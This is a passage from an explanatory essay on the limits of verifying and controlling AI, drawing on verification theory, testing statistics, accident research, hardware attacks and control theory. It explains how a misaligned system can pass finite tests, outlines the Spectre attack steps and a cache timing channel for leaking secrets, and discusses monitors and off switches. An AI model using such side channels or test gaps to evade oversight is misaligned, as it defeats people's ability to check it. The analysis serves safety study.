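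Deep Thought 1.0 could do something similar if it could prove directly from its successor's design that the successor would do no harm. It could also give its successor weaker axioms that it can prove reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

### One AI checking another

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI to supervise another does not solve the problem of verifying safety. A supervisor less capable than the AI it checks can examine only part of that AI's behaviour and might miss harmful behaviour in the rest. If the supervisor could examine all of it, it would itself be a general AI whose safety nobody could verify, so it would need another supervisor, and so on without end.

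This is a good argument against relying on supervisors that only watch how an AI behaves. The weaker supervisor in his proof sees the AI's responses to a finite list of inputs, so an AI could respond well to those and badly to all others. But a supervisor that can read the program is not limited to a list. For example, anyone who reads a program that doubles whole numbers can see that its output is always even, without testing every number.

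*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that has one setting, *θ*, between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 for every input above *θ* and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. Suppose a tester tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Every aligned system will output 1 for all nine, but so will a misaligned one with *θ* = 0.06. A sound tester therefore has to refuse all of these systems.

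With more tests, a sound tester can refuse a smaller range of aligned systems, but may still have to refuse some. Agarwal proves that for any *n* tests chosen in advance, the limit on *θ* could lie where the tester has to refuse aligned systems across a range of at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)). That is 0.05 for nine tests and 0.0005 for 999. But an inspector who can read *θ* only has to compare it with the limit.

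The chain of supervisors can also end with something simple. A very capable AI could write a program and search for a proof that it is safe, and a short, fixed program could check the proof. This checker wouldn't need to be intelligent or know how the AI found the proof. People would still have to trust the checker and the computer it runs on, but they could examine it much more thoroughly than they could examine an AI.

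### Programs that nobody wrote to be proved

CSER's researchers think much useful work on AI safety is possible despite the theorems. They point out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers have proved that an operating system does what its designers specified. CSER's researchers also think it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle.

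Neural networks are an exception to the reply that engineers can prove things about a program because they wrote it and know what each part is for. Nobody writes a network's rules. Training adjusts numbers, sometimes billions or more, until the results are good, and this does not give developers an explanation they could turn into a proof. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and considers this a major potential source of risk. Melo and colleagues want developers to design safety in from the start instead of trying to prove that a finished model is safe.

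Current methods do have the weakness this reply describes, but that weakness does not depend on Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that today's language models can process only a limited amount of text with limited numerical precision, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The relevant limit is that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some tools give exact answers but can take impractically long on large networks. Faster tools can prove that a network behaves correctly, but only for a limited range of inputs.

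Developers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by proving something about the software around the network. In the shop, a huge neural network could decide whom to pay and how much, while a 20-line program enforced the daily limit of $100. A proof about that program would hold whatever the network had learned, as long as every payment had to go through it. This works because "at most $100 a day" is easy to specify exactly. If the network also gave customers advice, nobody would know how to write a 20-line program that reliably blocked every misleading answer.

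## Can every scenario, component and physical effect be foreseen?

Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, makes an exception for a program that plays tic-tac-toe and never learns. He calls it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe" because people can verify its source code. The game has only 5,478 possible positions, so a programmer can store a reply to each one in a table and have a computer check them all in less than a second.

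Yampolskiy's description fits the program's source code, but nobody could foresee everything that might happen to the machine that runs it. If each reply takes up four bits, the table fills 21,912 bits of memory. A worn-out memory cell or a particle from space can flip any of them, so the table can be wrong by one bit in 21,912 ways and by two bits in about 240 million. The programmer also didn't check the power supply, the screen or the cable between them.

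Few people would worry about this machine, however. If its only connection to the world is a screen, a flipped bit can at worst make it play badly or stop working. The same ignorance is more serious when a machine drives a car or flies an aircraft.

### Too many cases to test

A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs per second would take 585 years, but a proof can cover them all because addition follows a rule. Traffic doesn't follow such a rule, and nobody can list every situation a self-driving car might meet. People can instead drive the car a long way and count the crashes.

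Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far they would have to drive. In 2013 about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of causing a death in any one mile would be 0.0000000109, and its chance of driving *n* miles without causing one would be

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ

Testers who want 95% confidence need *n* to be so large that such a car would have only a 5% chance of getting through the test. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

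*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The same method gives very different distances for other goals. The times below assume that 100 cars drive day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| What the test has to establish with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The injury rate is below that of human drivers, if nobody is hurt in the test | 3.9 million | 2 months |
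| The death rate is below that of human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, if one person dies in the test | 435 million | 20 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is similar to that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

Google's test cars drove themselves only 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Fleets that carry passengers collect miles much faster. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, passed 100 million miles without a driver in July 2025, so 275 million is now achievable. But collecting evidence this way means testing the cars on customers, and strictly speaking the count of miles starts again whenever the company changes the software.

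Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that nobody would build an autonomous car without first taking many precautions. They think it more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence engineers already have.

For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, but see a 10% chance that they have made a mistake and it causes 10. After 30 million miles without a death, they can be 99.4% sure that they have the safer car. If the mistake would lead to only 2 deaths per 100 million miles, the same drive raises their confidence from 90% to just 93%. Test driving therefore takes much longer to reveal a slightly bad car than a very dangerous one.

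Both calculations also assume that future roads will resemble past ones. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

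Removing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. Using data from one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that the program would meet the standard only after testers had removed 23 bugs, and that finding the last of these would take 340,000 years. Testing is practical for software that rarely receives input. If a program receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, they can expect to see a failure within about 16 months. But flight software typically handles at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so testers working at that rate cannot cover years of flying in months. Aircraft software may still be safe, but anyone with good reason to trust it must be relying on more than testing, such as knowledge of how it works.

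### Parts that interact

Testing each part of a machine separately is easier than testing the whole, but it misses faults that appear only when parts interact. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

One test can cover many interactions. A device with 30 on-off switches has more than a billion possible settings, yet eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of positions for any two switches. These tests would expose any fault that depends on only two switches, but could easily miss one that depends on five.

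Engineers often protect against failures by adding a spare part. If a main computer and its spare each fail on one flight in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in 10 billion. But programmers who work from the same specification may make the same mistake in both computers' software. If the spare also fails on 1% of the flights where the main computer does, both will fail on one flight in 10 million, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli warn that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low rates.

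In *Normal Accidents* (1984) the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems combine their parts in ways that make serious accidents inevitable. His best-known example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, but then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the reactor had too much.

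Perrow thought such accidents happen where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. Interactions are complex if parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see. Coupling is tight if one event leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a timetabling mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could manage this combination well. Tight coupling requires strict central rules, because there is no time for discussion, whereas complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

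Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other Berkeley researchers replied by studying organisations that seemed to do both, including air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier's crew followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency the person who knew most about the problem took charge, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. On the *Carl Vinson*, a seaman once reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His officers diverted airborne aircraft ashore until the crew found the tool, and commended him the next day.

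The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses in an organisation that appeared highly reliable, and precautions had caused some of them. For example, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its radar station at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a lost signal meant a Soviet attack. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base while carrying four hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the station, the Air Force might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

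The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later argued that Three Mile Island was not a good example of Perrow's theory. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors recommended warning other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. In his view, the accident was predictable and the industry failed to pass on what it knew.

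Perrow is hard to refute because he predicted that accidents would happen eventually, but not how often. Still, the carriers are good evidence that people can keep accidents rare without foreseeing every interaction, if they notice small problems early and are willing to stop work. The sailor's officers could tell that landing was unsafe without knowing where the tool was.

### Physical effects that designers leave out

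Engineers make machines predictable partly by ignoring most of physics. Voltages in a digital chip vary continuously, but designers follow rules that let them treat each one as a 0 or a 1. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) shows what can happen without those rules.

Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using only 100 cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted about 100,000 times too fast to measure the tones directly. Many people thought the task was impossible.

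Thompson had a computer search for a circuit instead of designing one himself. The computer created 50 random settings for the cells, each 1,800 bits long, and tested them on the real chip. It then produced the next generation of 50 by keeping the best setting and mixing and mutating the more successful ones. By about the 4,100th generation, the best circuit did the task perfectly as far as Thompson could see. The experiment took two to three weeks.

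To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held each cell's output constant in turn, and left it constant if the circuit still worked. Some cells were necessary even though no path of connections led from them to the output. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. An engineer who had only an accurate diagram of the connections would have removed these cells as useless and damaged the circuit.

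The computer selected circuits purely by their results, so it could select ones that relied on effects a designer would have excluded. Developers also select neural networks largely by results, so they may get a system that works for reasons they never considered. But unforeseen effects aren't always harmful, and in this case they helped the circuit do what Thompson wanted. He also identified the important cells by experiment, without knowing exactly how they worked.

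Attackers can exploit physical effects in hardware. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and the charges are packed so closely that repeatedly reading one row can disturb the rows next to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused errors this way in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program change data it has no permission to access just by reading its own. In 2015 researchers at Google used it to take control of a computer running Linux.

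Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits a technique for saving time. When a program reaches a decision that depends on slow data, the processor guesses the outcome and carries on, then discards the results if it guessed wrong. The attack works roughly as follows:

1. A program checks that a requested entry is on a list before it reads the entry. The attacker requests valid entries until the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed.
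2. The attacker requests an entry beyond the end of the list, where the computer has stored a password.
3. The processor guesses that the request is valid, reads a letter of the password and fetches an item that depends on that letter.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its results, but the item remains in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data.
5. The attacker measures which item loads fastest, which reveals the letter.

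The program contained the right check, and the processor gave the results described in its manual. Someone could have proved the program correct from its code and the manual, but neither specified how long each step would take.

### What a proof about a kernel covers

seL4 is the kernel, or core, of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices other programs can use. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification requires. They have also proved that, if people set the kernel up correctly, one program cannot change another's data, interfere with its resources or learn its secrets without permission.

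The seL4 kernel's developers report that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional error in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. They have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, which suggests that the proof accounts for the difference.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to trust:

- about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel
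- the hardware, which has to work as the model predicts, without faults or tampering
- devices that can write directly to memory, which must not overwrite the kernel
- the rules of logic and the program that checks the proof.

An inspector can concentrate on these few assumptions instead of reading the whole kernel. The developers have also shortened the list. An earlier proof in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* assumed that the compiler worked correctly. For some processors, the developers can now prove that the machine code matches the C code, which would expose a trap like the one Ken Thompson hid in the Unix compiler. But they expect that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. If a cosmic ray changes the memory, for example, the proof no longer applies.

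Timing is the most important effect that the proof left out. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains the problem with two programs, a Trojan that holds a secret and a Spy designed to obtain it. seL4 stops the Trojan from writing to the Spy's memory, but both programs use the same cache. The Trojan could send a 1 by filling the cache with its own data, or a 0 by leaving it alone. The Spy then measures how long it takes to read its own data, and a slow read means 1. seL4's developers knew about such channels and excluded them from the proof, so the theorem that secrets do not leak applies only to the channels in their model.

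Qian Ge and colleagues argued in *Time Protection* (2018) that operating systems should prevent timing leaks just as they protect memory. A kernel can do this by giving each program its own part of the cache. It can also clear the cache between programs and start the next one only after a fixed time has passed, so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing. But Ge's team found that common processors provided no way to clear some of their hidden internal state. Sison's group and researchers in Zurich have since tested a processor with the missing features, and work continues on a proof that the seL4 kernel prevents these leaks.

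A proof can't reveal an effect that its model leaves out. Once somebody discovers the effect, engineers can add it to the model and redesign the machine, but the machine may be vulnerable for a long time before then. Sison also describes a more ordinary gap, which is that programmers rely on seL4's English manual although nobody has fully proved that the kernel behaves as the manual leads them to expect.

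### Proving that AI is safe in the world

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proofs from software to the physical world. A drone would not take off, and a DNA synthesiser would not run, without a proof that the action met stated rules. An AI could write the programs and proofs, but not the program that checks them. That program can be as short as 300 lines, even if it has to cover all of mainstream mathematics.

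Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events must violate safety, and a superintelligent adversary may find it. This is correct for a completely described machine. But a proof may exist that people haven't found, and even if a violation is possible, an attacker may not have time to reach it. No one has proved that the ciphers protecting most bank transfers are unbreakable, yet the best of them have resisted decades of attack.

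Dalrymple and colleagues, whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, call this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts, which a pump that gives a hospital patient morphine can illustrate:

- A world model describes how the machine affects its surroundings, such as how morphine affects breathing in different patients.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. For example, the chance that the pump stops a patient's breathing must be below a certain limit.
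- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, that the machine meets the specification if the model is right.

The model can be incomplete as long as it has enough detail to check the specification, and it can allow for human behaviour without predicting it. If the pump is safe for every possible sequence of button presses, nobody has to know which buttons the patient will press.

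The guarantee can also allow for mistakes in the model. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong at any step is at most *ε*, and the verifier proves that the machine is safe for *n* steps as long as the model is right. The chance that the machine is really safe for all *n* steps is then at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If *ε* is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. The machine may do much better, because an error in the model need not cause harm, but the guarantee becomes weak over long periods unless the model is extremely accurate.

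One objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to build good models too. This reply isn't convincing, because a plan needs only one route that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every route to harm. Their better reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes those assumptions explicit so that others can criticise them.

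In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that people will get strong guarantees about the physical world in the near future. Engineers verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

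Living things are even harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone, scientists would have to simulate her whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. To start the simulation, scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body. A project at Google that mapped one-millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

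A reader replied that Dickson was attacking a claim nobody had made, because the proposals included narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That would require comparing sequences with a list, not simulating people. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI to refuse to synthesise any design that is not "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's objection to this is sound. The narrower goal is realistic, although a list does not protect against pathogens missing from it.

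Dickson also asks how the owner of a synthesiser could know that it matches the one in the proof and has no manufacturing defect or hidden circuit. He expects people would have to keep inspecting it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but agrees that many papers claim too much for it.

People can make things much safer without proving that they are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. Dickson notes that bridge engineers achieved this with models that give estimates, not guarantees.

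### Proofs written by AI

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on AI that can write proofs quickly, and AI has become much better at this. In 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that an AI system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) went further and verified a whole kernel, xv6, with the help of AI agents. xv6 is a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code, and its programmers did not design it to be easy to verify. The proof covers the machine code, including the start-up code and low-level instructions that seL4's proof assumes are correct. It is about 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, but the project took only 102 days. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof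 and helped design the specifications. They did not have to read the proofs that the agents wrote, because a separate program checked them.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and an error in the official model of the processor. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but argued that models and specifications would remain the hard part. The error in the processor model supports his argument, since a correct proof from a wrong model can be worthless. But the attempt at a proof also revealed the error.

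The theorem about xv6 states what the system may display after someone types a command, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will display anything, so a computer that did nothing would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover leaks of data from one program to another.

Researchers have also begun to apply proofs to what neural networks learn. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that learned to add numbers from examples. An automated method turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that this code adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the examples. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it helped that correct addition is easy to specify exactly.

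### Limiting harm without foreseeing its cause

A fuse protects the wiring of a house even if nobody has foreseen what will go wrong. It contains a thin wire that melts if the current rises too high, whether the cause is a broken kettle, a flooded socket or a mouse that has chewed through a cable. The electrician who installs the fuse only has to know that a large current can start a fire and that all the current in the circuit passes through the fuse.

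People don't have to foresee every cause of harm, but they do have to know what kinds of harm are possible and how each could reach someone. A fuse in a British plug may let through 13 amperes, but less than a tenth of an ampere can kill a person, so the fuse does little for someone who touches a live wire. Engineers had to recognise electric shock as a separate danger and develop another device, which cuts off the power when current leaks to earth. Similarly, seL4's proof ruled out leaks through memory but not through timing, and the designers of memory chips had not expected that reading data could change what was stored.

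Someone can also defeat a fuse by replacing it with a nail, and an intelligent machine might do something similar. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that erases its secret keys or disables itself when sensors detect tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger this protection to disable the hardware, which would be serious if people depended on it.

This approach works better when a machine has fewer ways to affect the world. The tic-tac-toe machine has only its screen, and a simple circuit could block anything except a picture of the board. All 240 million faulty tables would then be harmless, even though nobody had examined them. A program can likewise cap an AI agent's payments, but the agent's advice is much harder to limit. A fuse also doesn't prevent harm that builds up slowly from a current just below its limit.

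## How much must a controller know and be able to do?

A fuse needs no information about what caused a dangerous current and has only one response, while a pilot needs a great deal of information and many possible responses. Several theorems establish how much information and how many responses any controller needs. They come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems, and from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, animals and organisations. The theorems apply to people as well as machines, so they also limit what people can achieve when supervising AI.

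### Parts that a controller cannot reach or see

A system is controllable if its inputs can move it from any state to any other. It is observable if someone can work out its state from the available measurements. Suppose a house has a heater in the living room and an unheated pantry next door. Let *h* and *p* be the temperatures of the living room and pantry, in degrees above the temperature outside, and let *u* be the heating during one hour. If the wall between the rooms lets no heat through, then an hour later

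*h*′ = 0.8*h* + *u*
*p*′ = 0.5*p*

The heater does not appear in the second equation, so it cannot warm the pantry, however powerful it is. This system is not controllable. If the builder uses a thinner wall, the second equation might become

*p*′ = 0.5*p* + 0.2*h*

Now suppose the same heater can also warm the pantry through the living room. To bring the living room from 0 to 10 degrees and the pantry from 0 to 3 in two hours, *u* has to be 15 in the first hour and −2 in the second. The system is controllable in theory, but the heater can't do this because it can't supply negative heating. Åström (2000), in *Limitations on Control System Performance*, lists a device's physical limits among the factors that restrict every control system, along with disturbances and uncertainty about how the system behaves.

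A thermometer in the pantry is enough to observe both rooms. If it shows 3 degrees and an hour later 3.5, the living room must have been at (3.5 − 0.5 × 3) / 0.2 = 10 degrees at the first reading. We couldn't work out the pantry's starting temperature from a thermometer in the living room, however accurate it was, because in these equations the pantry doesn't affect the living room.

A part that nobody can control is not always a problem. The pantry behind the thick wall only cools to the outside temperature, but a fire in there that doubled in size every hour would put the owner in serious trouble.

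Random influences, or noise, make perfect control even harder. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove that control is perfect only if noise makes no difference to the final state, given the starting state and the controller's action. Heating a house where someone may open a window does not meet this condition, but the temperature may still be controlled well enough to keep the owner comfortable.

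### Enough different responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a lever should stay at notch 0, but the wind pushes it forward by 0 to 15 notches. A regulator measures the push and can pull the lever back by 0, 4, 8 or 12 notches. The table gives the lever's final position.

| Push | Pull 0 | Pull 4 | Pull 8 | Pull 12 |
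|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | **0 to 3** | −4 to −1 | −8 to −5 | −12 to −9 |
| 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 | **0 to 3** | −4 to −1 | −8 to −5 |
| 8 to 11 | 8 to 11 | 4 to 7 | **0 to 3** | −4 to −1 |
| 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 | 8 to 11 | 4 to 7 | **0 to 3** |

At best, the regulator can limit the lever to four possible positions. With any single response, the 16 pushes lead to 16 different positions, so each position can occur at most once per response. With four responses, each position can therefore result from at most four pushes, so 16 pushes need at least 16/4 = 4 positions. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, measures variety in logarithms. On that scale, the wind has 4 bits of variety and the regulator has 2, so at least 2 bits remain in the lever's position.

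The law is about the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. A regulator that could pull by 0, 1, 2 or 3 notches would also have four responses, but after a push of 15 it would leave the lever at least 12 notches out of place.

The law also assumes that each disturbance needs its own answer, which is often false. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B gin or brandy, and Mr C red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds only whisky, gin and sherry, but the butler can serve any of the guests, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B. Similarly, if someone fits the lever with a stop at notch 0, the regulator can deal with all 16 pushes by pulling the lever back as far as it will go. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell protects it from many kinds of blow, with a fencer, who has to parry each thrust differently.

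To argue that people can't control an AI because it can do more things than they can respond to individually, one therefore also has to show that those things need different responses. For example, locking an account is a single response that stops a million different fraudulent payments.

Chin and colleagues include time in their account of variety. A controller must have enough power to intervene, be able to intervene often enough, and make decisions that use the power it has.

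### Why correcting errors leaves some error

A thermostat in a water bath acts only after the temperature has changed. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would receive no sign that anything had disturbed the bath and could not respond. A regulator that acts only on errors therefore can't prevent all of them.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow in an icy wind. Part of the cow's brain raises heat production when its blood cools, but the cow rarely needs this because nerves in its skin detect the cold air first. Regulation that responds to errors always leaves some variation, while regulation that responds to their causes can in principle be perfect.

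The quantity being controlled may vary only slightly or briefly. When a car with cruise control starts up a long, even hill, it loses a little speed. The controller adds up the shortfall over time and opens the throttle further until the car returns to exactly the set speed. This works because the slope is steady. More generally, under certain conditions, a controller can cancel a regular disturbance completely, but only if it contains something that reproduces the disturbance's pattern. Control theorists call this the internal model principle.

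Companies can test an AI system before release to find possible causes of harm, and they can also correct errors by improving their safeguards after incidents. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the word "control" only for measures that act beforehand or in real time. Error correction is often easier because it doesn't require foreseeing the cause of harm, but it can't help if nobody survives the first error.

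### Must a controller contain a model?

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than the title of their paper seems to imply. The title suggests that people can control a machine only if they have a model of it in their heads, which would be discouraging for anyone who supervises a machine too complex to understand.

In the proof, the state of the system *s* and the regulator's response *r* together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gave one response to a state and sometimes another, with different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring one of them, so it wasn't optimal after all. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing any worse. What remains is a rule that gives one response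 for each state:

*r* = *h*(*s*)

This rule is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They accept that some optimal regulators don't follow such a rule, but call these unnecessarily complex. For example, someone who tosses a coin on rainy days to choose between an umbrella and a raincoat stays as dry as someone who always takes the umbrella, but the weather doesn't determine her choice.

The rule may also be trivial, since "always do the same thing" counts as one. By this definition, a heater that keeps a bedroom at exactly 60 °C is optimal, because outcomes need only be predictable, not good. The proof also assumes the regulator can respond to the system's exact state, which real regulators often can't measure. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *From Maps to Metabolism*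 (2026) still reports the theorem as proof that every good regulator must contain a model.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem by changing what "model" means. They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting states, it and its surroundings stay within an acceptable range for ever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently when its sensors receive new input. But the observer partly chooses these beliefs, which may be only that the surroundings are in some state the agent can cope with. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) instead treats the regulator and the world as two computing machines that exchange signals, and derives probabilistic versions of the theorem.

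None of these results requires a supervisor to understand everything about a machine. For example, the 20-line program that caps a shop's daily payments doesn't need a model of how the neural network chooses whom to pay.

### One bit of order for each bit of information

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd published a limit on what information can do for a controller, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They measure disorder by entropy, which is 4 bits for a lever that is equally likely to be in any of 16 positions, because four yes-or-no answers are enough to locate it. Their bound is

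Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*

Here Δ*H*(closed) is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves when it measures the system, Δ*H*(open) is the most it could achieve without measuring, and *I* is the information it gathers about the system's state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch achieves nothing, because the switch is just as random after a blind flip. If the controller looks first, it gains one bit of information and can always make sure the switch ends up off. With the lever, too little information has the same effect as too few responses. If a sensor shows only which group of four notches the lever is in, the controller gets 2 bits of information and has to leave at least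 2 bits of disorder, even if it can pull the lever any distance.

The term Δ*H*(open) matters for off switches. A button that always turns the switch off removes the same bit of disorder without any measurement, because the switch ends up off whichever state it started in. A working off switch does this to a whole machine, so people can shut the machine down without understanding it, however complicated it is. But they lose its services and can't undo what it has already done.

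The number of bits a supervisor conveys does not measure how much her decisions matter. If she refuses one request in 1,000, she conveys only about 0.011 bits per decision on average, but that one refusal might prevent a disaster. Touchette and Lloyd themselves say that control takes more than reducing entropy.

### Control without a complete copy

The data-rate theorem states how much information a controller needs to keep an unstable system within bounds. *Control Capacity* (2017) explains it for a single quantity that grows by a factor *a* at each step unless the controller corrects it. The controller needs more than log₂|*a*| bits per step, and any rate above that is enough. If the quantity doubles at each step, the controller needs just over one bit per step.

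For example, suppose a drone's distance from its course doubles every second without correction, and gusts add a random shift that varies over a range of one metre. If the controller knows the drone's position to within *L* metres, *R* bits of new information narrow this to *L*/2^*R*. The controller moves the drone back towards its course, but a second later the remaining uncertainty has doubled and the gusts have added another metre:

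*L*′ = 2*L*/2^*R* + 1

| Information per second | Range in which the drone stays |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | Grows without limit |
| 1 bit, and a second bit every tenth second | At most 20 metres |
| 2 bits | 2 metres |
| 3 bits | 1.33 metres |
| Unlimited | 1 metre |

Below the minimum, control fails completely. Just above it, control works but is loose, and after a few bits more information hardly helps.

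The minimum information a controller needs depends only on the parts of a system that grow. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general formula for simple linear systems, which is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable parts' growth factors. If a machine has 1,000 independent quantities, of which three double at each step and the rest fade away, a controller needs just over three bits per step. It can ignore the other 997 for this purpose, so it needs far less than a complete copy of the machine.

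These figures assume a perfect connection and a controller that knows how the system behaves. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends the theory to controllers with inexact knowledge of the system. The growth may also be unpredictable, but *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) describes cases where a finite number of bits is still enough.

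An unreliable connection is a more serious problem. Sahai and Mitter prove in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that over many noisy connections, the chance of a large error falls only slowly as the size of the error increases, following a power law. The drone illustrates why. If each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, the controller will miss ten in a row about once in 10 billion tries, and its error will then have grown about a thousandfold. A better controller cannot remove this risk, although a better connection can reduce it.

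### A slow person and a fast machine

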